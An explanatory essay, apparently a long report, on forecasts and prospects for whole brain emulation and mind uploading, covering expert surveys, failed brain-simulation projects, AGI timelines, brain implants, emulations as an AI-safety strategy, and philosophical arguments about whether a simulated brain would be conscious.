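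The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for successful uploading. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. Under its schedule, people would control robot bodies through a brain-computer interface by 2020, move their living brains into artificial bodies by 2025, transfer their personalities to artificial brains by 2035, and live in hologram-like bodies by 2045. The 2025 deadline has passed, and no one's brain has been moved into an artificial body.

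In a 2017 post on the merge, Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075, but these weren't forecasts of brain emulation. People were guessing when humans would merge with machines or, failing that, when AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake them. This could happen without anyone ever scanning a brain.

| Forecaster | Date | What would have to happen |
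|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | by the end of the 2030s | A particular person's mind runs on a computer |
| Itskov | 2035 | A person moves to an artificial brain |
| Schons | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain runs on a computer |
| Allen Institute | a few decades from 2026 | Researchers emulate a human brain |
| Sandberg | 2064, if ever | Hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough |
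| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (median) | 2125 | An emulation behaves just like the brain it copies |
| Rahnev, the Georgia Tech neuroscientist | probably not within a century | A person uploads their mind |
| Altman, reporting others' guesses | 2025–2075 | Humans merge with machines or something overtakes them |

Kurzweil and Itskov give the earliest dates, although they are predicting the hardest event, the transfer of a particular person's identity to a computer. Someone who expects a generic emulation in the late 2040s has no reason to expect a person to survive such a transfer by 2035, and Schons himself calls transferring an identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder".

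### Why conscious computers could come sooner

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people about a wider class of events. They counted any computer system with subjective experience as a "digital mind", whether or not it copies a brain. The respondents included philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. Their median estimates of the chance that a digital mind would exist were:

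| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |
| Ever | 73% |

The halfway date for the first digital mind is 2050, 75 years before the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation. The two dates are compatible. If an emulated human brain would be conscious, the first digital mind can't come later than the first emulation, but it could come much earlier by another route. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought another route more likely. Their median estimates were 50% that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system, 15% that it would be a brain simulation, and 20% that there would never be a digital mind.

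Respondents favoured machine learning because such systems already exist and companies are spending heavily to improve them. When asked which systems could be conscious in principle, however, they gave brain simulations 88% and machine learning systems 70%. One respondent thought language models were much less likely to be conscious than more exotic hardware, but that the far greater investment in them might make up for this.

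In *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore systems whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was much lower than a typical human's. An emulated worm wouldn't count, even if it felt something. Without this rule, some of the dates might have been earlier still.

Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. Answers also varied a lot by profession. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among specialists in digital minds and among AI researchers and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so another seven could easily have given a different figure. But predicting when things will happen is their job, and the two groups closest to the subject gave estimates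 more than three times as high. Caviola called the survey's estimates "quite high" and "a bit surprising" on PRISM's podcast *A Future with Digital Minds?*.

However, a larger and more representative survey found something similar. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience, and the median respondent in each group gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050, according to Caviola and Saad.

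These forecasts are harder to check than the emulation forecasts. Researchers can compare an emulated fly with a living one, but they have no agreed test for whether a computer feels anything. The respondents gave a 4.5% chance that a digital mind would exist by the end of 2025, and even now that the year is over, nobody can say for certain whether one did.

### How earlier promises turned out

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of brain tissue. In 2009 he said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". John Horgan objected in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that neither Markram's simulation nor a rival "cat brain" from IBM could do the simplest things a waking brain does. Both lacked senses and could not control a body. Markram had accused the IBM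 team of "mass deception" for using neurons that were too simple.

By 2015 Blue Brain had published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The model was serious scientific work, but a human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. Markram's deadline for simulating a human brain passed in 2019, and the project ended in 2024 without having done so.

Markram helped persuade the European Union to back the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned cost of about €1 billion. Its early publicity promised a simulation of the human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and the project moved away from Markram's goal towards shared tools and data. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and EBRAINS, a digital platform for researchers, but no working model of a human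 brain. A respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey cited it as a reason to doubt that emulation will come soon, naming it among past projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals".

Markram's date was wrong by a wide margin. It should have drawn suspicion from the start, because he was seeking a ten-year grant for the project and so had a reason to promise success within ten years. Sandberg's 2014 model, which was not tied to a funding bid, gave only a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040. Yet even Sandberg cited the Human Brain Project as a sign that the necessary research was getting under way.

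*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covers 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. Experts' dates disagreed widely and looked much like those of non-experts and those of older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the predictions placed the event 15 to 25 years ahead, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon.

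Forecasters are often suspected of predicting that such technology will arrive just in time to save them. In the 1990s, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who predicted mind uploading tended to expect it around the time they turned 70. Armstrong and Sotala also tested predictions about AI for this pattern, and found no tendency to place its arrival just before the forecaster's likely death.

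Their data concerned AI, where a forecaster's own survival is less directly at stake, so the suspicion could still be true of uploading. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be about 90 at the end of the 2030s. Itskov, born in 1980, would be 55 when people are supposed to move to artificial brains. The neuroscientists' answers don't fit the pattern, since almost nobody who answered in 2024 will be alive in 2125. Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is a little over 20 years from when he wrote, in the range where so many AI predictions fell. That is a reason to take his error bars as seriously as his date, though it doesn't make him wrong.

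Armstrong and Sotala had a more general explanation for the poor record. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on their predictions and can break a problem into familiar parts. Someone who predicts the cost of scanning a cubic millimetre of brain will soon find out how accurate they were, but nobody has received feedback on a prediction about a finished human emulation.

### When experts were too slow

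Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was useless to ask for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain. The MICrONS project has since mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, a feat the Allen Institute describes as "long thought impossible". The map isn't exact yet, because most of it still needs proofreading, but few people would now call the task impossible.

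Schons changed his mind faster. When he read Wellcome's estimates for the mouse in 2023, he found the idea of brain emulation "absurd". Within three years, advances in scanning and proofreading had persuaded him that his readers might live to see a human brain running on a computer.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom's error shows that a new method can bring progress much sooner than even a leading expert expects.

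Emulation is less likely than Go programs to surprise people suddenly, because a Go program can play thousands of games overnight, while a laboratory needs far longer to preserve, stain and scan tissue. But Sandberg points out that if computers and scanners are ready and only an understanding of neurons is missing, one discovery in neuroscience could quickly lead to a working emulation, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress.

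In these examples, the forecasts that proved too slow concerned a single task, such as mapping a block of tissue or winning a board game, whereas Markram's concerned an entire brain. Emulating an entire brain requires many things to go right, and a delay in any of them delays the result. In Sandberg's formula, likewise, the emulation arrives only when the slowest requirement is met. A breakthrough in scanning is therefore a good reason to expect connectomes sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a human emulation sooner.

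Forecasts for smaller brains can be checked sooner. Eon Systems' two-year target for a mouse ends in 2028, and Schons's forecast for a fly or a larval zebrafish is 2029 to 2034. If by then someone has a fly model that predicts the activity of neurons it wasn't fitted to, and that learns as flies do, the neuroscientists' forecast of 2045 for a worm will look much too late. If nobody does, the condition Schons attached to his forecast for a human brain will still be unmet, and his date of the late 2040s will be hard to defend.

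## Would advanced AI bring these futures closer or make them matter less?

Most forecasts of brain emulation depend on how much help researchers get from AI. Schons's date of the late 2040s allows for software that traces neurons, but not for AI that can do most of a neuroscientist's thinking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, predicts that emulation will take decades without artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. With it, the memo predicts, emulation could follow in a year or a few years. If that is right, the date of the first emulated human brain depends mostly on when AGI arrives.

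### When forecasters expect AGI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale to the public and outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

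The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, expects its milestones much sooner, but they aren't the same event. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

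| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
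| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November date from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts are now conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Hassabis has also changed his forecast. He was still saying five to ten years in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, according to Inc. Russia.

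The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a simple version of its calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

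That gives spring 2028. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its method underestimated them. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only about a year. The assumption that the gain keeps doubling is weaker, because part of the evidence for the trend is Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up.

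Shorter timelines have nevertheless been more accurate lately than longer ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also underestimated progress, predicting that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks lasting three to four hours with 80% reliability. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

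None of this tests whether AI can speed up work on brain tissue. Handling tissue is different from writing software, and the institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work.

### What AI could take over

AI could most obviously help with tracing neurons, and according to the memo, AGI will probably make both tracing and proofreading essentially free. AI could also choose the most informative experiments, design better neuron models and fit them to recordings. It might even replace some experiments. Instead of growing a neuron in a dish and stimulating it, researchers could simulate the molecules at a synapse and calculate how its strength changes. This currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the physical experiment, but better algorithms could reduce that.

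Some people have expected even more. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, on uploading a human brain within five years. He thought transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, could learn the brain's structure much as they had learned language, and that scanning every synapse could take one year and cost less than $100 million. The five years end in 2028, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at that level of detail.

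Software is also the part of the work that needs the least improvement. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the short version of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that better models mainly require more and better experimental data. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply "across a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies". For example, the Wellcome Trust's plan for the mouse connectome uses 20 microscopes. Without more of them, imaging would still take about five years, even if AI did everything else instantly.

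Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about biology in general. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He doesn't predict a faster pace because work with cells and animals and clinical trials all take time. He is less hopeful about mind uploading, which he considers almost certainly possible in principle. He thinks technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond those 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI. This is an informed opinion, but he discusses uploading only briefly and gives little argument for it.

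### A year of laboratory work

The LessWrong memo tries to work out how quickly anyone could emulate a human brain if AGI arrived tomorrow. It divides the work into three stages:

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Neurons in a dish need 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan and emulate a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
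| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

In the first stage, researchers would grow one batch of neurons to discover the rules and another to check them. If they could do most of this work with molecular simulations, two batches might be enough. Otherwise, the author expects they would need three or four.

Next, researchers would scan a mouse's brain, run the emulation, compare its behaviour with a real mouse's, and fix whatever was wrong. They would do this before scanning a human because the scan destroys the brain, so they couldn't go back for anything they had missed.

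For the human scan, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and process huge numbers of them at once. More machines could handle more blocks at a time, but wouldn't make the gel used in expansion microscopy set any faster.

The three stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The author gives about 6 months as a very optimistic estimate, presumably with some overlap between stages, and says the work could easily take more than 12.

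### How solid is the estimate?

This is one person's rough estimate. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing, and labels the appendices, which contain many of the cost estimates, as Claude's work. The steps are still clear enough to check, and several look optimistic.

One problem is making enough microscopes. Even with the faster design, which nobody has built yet, a human scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the rest while other laboratories were still studying neurons in dishes, which might give the factories less than a year.

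The mouse stage is even harder to believe. Imaging a mouse brain in a month would take only about 80 of the same microscopes, but mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders six years, according to the McGovern Institute. AGI would remove most of the proofreading, but researchers would still have to compare the emulation with a living mouse. Checking whether an emulated mouse still learns normally after six months means waiting for the living mouse to age six months. Two to four months is enough to catch gross errors, but not to show whether an emulated person would still be recognisable a year later.

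The memo's timeline also has an ambiguous starting point. Its question is what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow, but its answer assumes that *superintelligent* AI, far more capable than any human, has removed every obstacle except the physical ones. A system that only just met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI might take years to reach that point.

The estimate could also be too long if someone found a faster way to scan. One proposal is to use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes the claim that this would be much faster than expansion microscopy. According to the memo, however, researchers have only used it on pieces of brain tens of micrometres across, at a speed that would take millions of years to scan a human brain. The memo's author admits to not having looked very hard for methods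 nobody has thought of.

The memo's year is better read as the earliest date for a project that begins immediately, has more than $10 billion to spend and makes almost no mistakes. Even on that reading, if Hassabis is right about AGI, a human emulation could arrive in the early 2030s, about two decades before the FRI panel's median date for AGI alone.

### Implants still need patients

Trials of brain implants are harder to shorten. AI already helps decode brain signals, and it could help Merge Labs design the molecules the company hopes will connect with neurons. But researchers still have to follow patients for two years to learn whether an implant stays safe that long. AGI in 2028 would come too late to shorten Neuralink's pivotal trial by much, so the earliest date for a first approval would still be about 2030.

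Healthy people who want to merge with a computer would wait longer, since the technology would need separate trials in healthy people. Any method that puts new genes into neurons would probably also need years of follow-up, because some harms appear late. Regulators might eventually accept shorter trials if researchers showed that better models of the body predict what happens in patients.

### What an emulated worker would cost

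If AGI does make emulation possible, it will also do much of what people might want emulations for. The memo estimates that one emulated brain would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, or the equivalent in other chips. At $2 an hour per chip, renting these would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work.

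The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. With 1% of the world's computing power in the memo's forecast for the end of 2027, someone could run about 50 emulations. Chips will get cheaper, but that will make AI cheaper to run too.

Engineers could try to reduce the computation needed by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The author thinks this might work for predicting the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. But training the network to imitate how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years could require running the full emulation for years first. A network that copied only the emulation's outputs would also not be an emulation itself.

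Based on these figures, the business case for emulated office workers is poor. But someone who hopes to go on living as an upload presumably won't care that an AI costs less for the same work.

### Merging so as not to be left behind

Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI for a different reason, to avoid being left behind by it or drawn into conflict with it. In his 2017 post on the merge, Altman called humans the first species to design its own descendants. He thought people would either create digital intelligence and fade away or find a way to join it, and he wanted humans and AI to be on the same team.

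If the short AGI forecasts are right, people will have to deal with very capable AI years before healthy people can buy an implant that improves their thinking. Those forecasts could be wrong, and under some from the Forecasting Research Institute, there would be several more decades to develop implants. But a plan to survive AI by using implants has little value if it works only when AI arrives later than the short forecasts predict.

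A person might also slow the joint system down. Suppose an AI takes one second over each step of a task and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, for a total of eleven seconds. Making the AI 100 times faster would reduce the total to only 10.01 seconds, while the same AI working alone would finish the step in 0.01 seconds. In chess, teams of a person and a program once beat the best programs playing alone, but people had less to add as the programs improved. A company with rivals would be under pressure to remove the person.

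Supporters can reply that a person could set the goals, check the results now and then, and leave the rest to the machine instead of approving every step. That would preserve most of the speed, but a person could do it just as well with a keyboard. Supporters could also say that going slower is worthwhile if it keeps people in control. It may be, but rivals would then have to accept the same limit, and an agreement between companies or governments would secure that without surgery.

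Another problem with Altman's hope for a single team is that an implant able to write to the brain gives the AI a way to influence what its user wants. If the two then agree, it may be because the AI has changed what the person wants.

A more modest proposal is to use brain-computer interfaces to make AI safer without making people faster. At the Foresight workshop, one group set out to map how such devices might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The group noted that most of these ideas were untested. It came third in the participants' vote and received $1,000.

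### Emulated people as a safer kind of AI

The workshop's main subject was a more ambitious idea, that trustworthy emulated people might help keep powerful AI under control if they existed before it or soon afterwards. An emulated person would be intelligent software with human values, because it would be based directly on a human brain. Foresight Institute says the idea depends on AGI not arriving too soon, on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation a great deal, and on that speedup not creating other dangers.

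The first condition has become harder to meet since 2023. Schons began studying emulation mainly in the hope of reducing AI's risks, but says he is now less certain it would help because AI is developing so fast.

On the second condition, the memo's author thinks the best chance for emulations is a worldwide pause in AI development that gives them time to catch up. Extra funding would then help only if it brought emulations forward from just after the pause collapsed to just before. If the pause has a chance *h* of collapsing each month, building emulations takes *T* months, and the funding saves Δ months, the chance that it makes the difference is about:

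P ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

The author guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12. P is then at most 0.9%, and the memo settles on 0.3%. The author multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that a pause is possible, and a cut of 10 percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if emulations arrive in time:

0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.0003%, or three in a million

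Someone who estimated each of the two chances at 50% would get an answer 25 times as large. So the calculation can't settle whether the money would be well spent, but it shows how many things would have to go right.

Even if an emulation arrived in time, it might not deserve trust. Small changes in brain chemistry alter people's moods, memory and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a decent person would be in circumstances no human has experienced, perhaps with copies of itself and great power. The memo adds that developers can see inside AI models better than they could see inside emulations, and will have tested the models far more.

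A computer running an emulation would store the state of every neuron, so researchers could inspect it in as much detail as any AI model. That weakens the point about seeing inside, though they might well find the emulation just as hard to understand. People also have long experience of judging human character, and could choose a volunteer whose record they knew. But power has corrupted plenty of people with good records, and making an emulated person much cleverer would change them far more than any drug could.

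### Could the research itself be dangerous?

Some people who worry about AI think research on emulation is harmful even though a finished emulation might be wonderful. Emulating a whole person requires many advances, some much harder than others, so researchers may be able to copy parts of how the brain learns long before they can emulate a person. AI companies could use those parts to build more powerful machines, and the emulated people who were supposed to keep the machines in check might never exist. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data makes the problem worse, since the result may be capable without being very human.

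Copying a brain without understanding it might avoid this problem, because AI companies would have less to borrow. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* casts doubt on whether this can be done. Its author spends days on puzzles such as why certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. If the copying fails at first, researchers will probably need to understand details like this to find out why.

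Another answer is to support only the safer parts of the research. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues for mapping the brain's wiring. A map doesn't reveal the rules by which neurons learn, which AI companies would presumably want most. That makes mapping safer for now, but anyone who wants a working emulation will eventually need the rules too.

The memo argues that the danger is small because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. It roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. This is fair evidence about the near future, when emulation research will mostly produce maps and microscopes. It is weaker evidence about a project close to success, because nobody has run one, and the warning is mainly about that stage.

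How much the warning matters also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI comes by 2030, emulation research will have had little time to speed up its arrival. If AGI takes until 2050 or later, researchers could discover a great deal about how brains learn while AI companies can still use it, though emulations would also be more likely to be ready in time.

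## Could a simulated brain be conscious, and would the person survive?

People who call mind uploading impossible, rather than just far off, usually doubt Weber's assumption that a copied brain would have a mind or his assumption that the person would survive. Even if a laboratory solved every problem of scanning and computing, the resulting machine might talk like the dead person but feel nothing, or it might have feelings but be someone new.

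### Swapping neurons for chips

The best-known argument for functionalism, the view that organisation is what makes a mind, comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers imagines someone replacing his neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same signals in response. The finished system, which he calls Robot, has a brain made entirely of silicon. It behaves exactly as he did, because every chip does what the original neuron did.

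Suppose Robot feels nothing. Chalmers is enjoying the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game when the procedure begins. By the end, Robot is at the same game, praising the uniforms without experiencing them. During the procedure, experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded away.

If consciousness vanished suddenly as silicon gradually replaced a person's neurons, replacing one neuron would turn off an entire field of experience, and swapping it back would restore that field. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump. If consciousness faded instead, a half-silicon person, whom he calls Joe, would see tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red. But Joe's brain would still work as it did before, so he would say that the red uniforms in front of him were vivid, and believe it. Joe would be conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he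 experienced, even though he wasn't ill, drugged or distracted.

Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he concludes Robot is conscious. More generally, he holds that two systems have the same experiences if they share the same organisation, in enough detail to determine how they would behave. For a brain, he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough. He thinks an unfeeling Robot involves no contradiction, but that the laws of the actual world rule it out.

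In his second version, Chalmers addresses someone who grants that Robot has experiences but thinks they might differ from his own, with blue in place of red. He divides the replacement into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to a change from red to blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. He then imagines having a silicon copy of that tenth of the brain installed in his head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original circuit. Each time someone flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would change from looking red to looking blue, or back. Yet he would notice nothing, because the rest of his brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, since the change is instant and he is looking straight at it.

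Chalmers admits some gaps in his argument, including speed. A circuit can't take over part of a living brain if it runs much faster or slower than the brain does. That would apply to a slow simulation like Fudan University's. He would instead run the experiment on a version at matching speed, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what someone saw.

### Where critics reject the argument

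Some critics don't believe chips could replace neurons. The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several of their reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The philosopher Rosa Cao points to nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that drifts freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules, which ties their signals to their metabolism. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, concludes that a brain with silicon parts would inevitably work and behave differently. If he is right, the critics don't have to explain how experience could disappear while behaviour stays the same.

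Chalmers can reply that his principle covers only systems that share a brain's organisation, so it still holds if silicon can't reproduce that organisation. That is correct, but a principle about silicon duplicates doesn't help people who hope to be uploaded if no such duplicates can exist. How serious this problem is depends on how much chemistry a model needs, the question Seung raised. An emulation could represent nitric oxide as numbers, though Seth suspects it would have to do so at too many points to be feasible. The biology gives a good reason to expect that an emulation would need more computation, but it doesn't yet show that emulation is impossible.

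Other critics accept that the chips would work but reject what Chalmers says about Joe. The philosopher John Searle imagined the patient going blind while his own voice, outside his control, reports seeing a red object. The patient knows he is going blind and is horrified, but can't say so. Chalmers answers that this horror, and a new belief such as "I'm going blind", would need some new activity in the brain, but the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have during a pleasant basketball game. His answer seems right to anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what the brain is doing.

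According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block complains that the argument begs the question. If consciousness does depend on what a brain is made of, then experience would change as the chips went in, but the person wouldn't necessarily notice. People can miss surprisingly large changes in a scene in front of them. Chalmers can reply that those people usually aren't attending to the thing that changes, whereas the person in the thought experiment is staring at the apple. He similarly argues that blind patients who insist they can see have a damaged ability to form beliefs, while Joe does not.

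Andreas Mogensen gives a different reply in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*. It relies on the assumption that the neural activity behind experience has a particular holistic structure, so that it can't be treated as a collection of separable parts. He calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

Chalmers's argument assumes that rational people are generally right about their own experience. This is reasonable, but all the evidence for it comes from people whose brains are made of living cells, so it can't show whether the same would be true of people with silicon brains. Performing the operation wouldn't settle the question either. Chalmers says he knows in advance that he would report no change, and a critic can reply that the chips guarantee that report whether or not he feels anything. The argument does show that anyone who thinks a working silicon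 duplicate would be unconscious has to accept either that experience can vanish suddenly or that there could be people like Joe.

### Does anything get wet in a simulated storm?

In 1980 Searle gave what is still the most popular reason for thinking that a simulated brain would be unconscious. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a mind to understand anything than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to get us wet. Seth makes the same comparison with weather forecasting and digestion. A simulation of digestion doesn't break down any food, because digestion depends partly on what happens to particular materials.

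The comparison with rain works less well for some other things. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, one contributor points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. A good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious if consciousness is like arithmetic, but not if it is like rain. The fact that simulated rain doesn't make a computer wet doesn't show which of these is true.

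Seth accepts much of this. He says that simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing, and that no one has shown this for consciousness. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, approach the question from the functionalist side and reach a compatible conclusion. They claim that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness, though they don't claim that every brain simulation would be conscious.

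Kanai and Ma also set a stricter standard than behaviour. A machine could behave just like a person by looking up its responses in a gigantic table that covers every possible series of inputs, but nothing inside it would correspond to the person's memories or perceptions influencing one another. Kanai and Ma would count a machine as conscious only if its internal parts responded to interference as the brain's parts do, and if those parts were causally active at the time. A film of a brain fails this test, and so does a connectome stored on a disk. A running emulation might pass, depending on how the computer is organised.

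Their central theorem is that if consciousness depends only on internal causal organisation, a computer with the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it is useful because critics must then specify what a simulation lacks. Critics could fairly ask functionalists to be specific too, since nobody has worked out which organisation matters or why it should feel like anything.

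### What being alive might add

Seth suggests that what is missing is life. Biological naturalism, as he uses the term, is the claim that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them to keep blood pressure, temperature and so on within survivable limits. He thinks emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive and rebuild its own parts. Seth therefore sees no clear division between what a brain does and what it is, whereas a computer's designers deliberately separate software from hardware.

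He also makes an argument about energy. Software that gives identical results on any machine needs constant error correction, which uses power. Brains use so little power that, if they compute at all, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue that performs them.

This may explain why human experience is so full of hunger, pain and fear. It gives weaker support to the claim that nothing without a metabolism can have any experience. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A robot that monitors its battery and predicts when it will need to recharge also regulates itself, though much more crudely. Seth could answer that the robot doesn't continually rebuild itself from the inside as a cell does. That difference is real, but he would still have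 to show that experience depends on it.

Seth doesn't claim to have refuted functionalism. He thinks present methods are unlikely to produce conscious machines, but that machine consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

### Why one theory counts transistors

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more exact reason for doubting that computers are conscious, one that doesn't depend on whether they are alive. Tononi and Koch (2014) explain in *Consciousness* how the theory applies to machines.

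Proponents of integrated information theory start from features of experience they consider self-evident, such as its unity. Someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has a single experience of it, not separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON". They then look for a physical property that matches these features. Roughly, they calculate how much the present state of a system's parts reveals about its possible past and future states. They then repeat the calculation with the system divided in two where the division loses the least information. The information lost is the integrated information, written Φ. Where several overlapping systems have some Φ, only the one with the most counts as conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with some Φ, but much less than either brain has, so the conversation does not count as conscious.

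The theory fits some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, which gives it a low Φ. The cortex is far more interconnected.

Because a transistor in a computer affects only a few others at a time, Tononi and Koch suspect that the hardware would break down into many tiny systems of very low Φ, whatever program was running. They write that even a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing", and compare it to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses very small systems of on-off units to show that a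 basic computer can be functionally equivalent to the system it simulates and still, under IIT, differ from it in experience.

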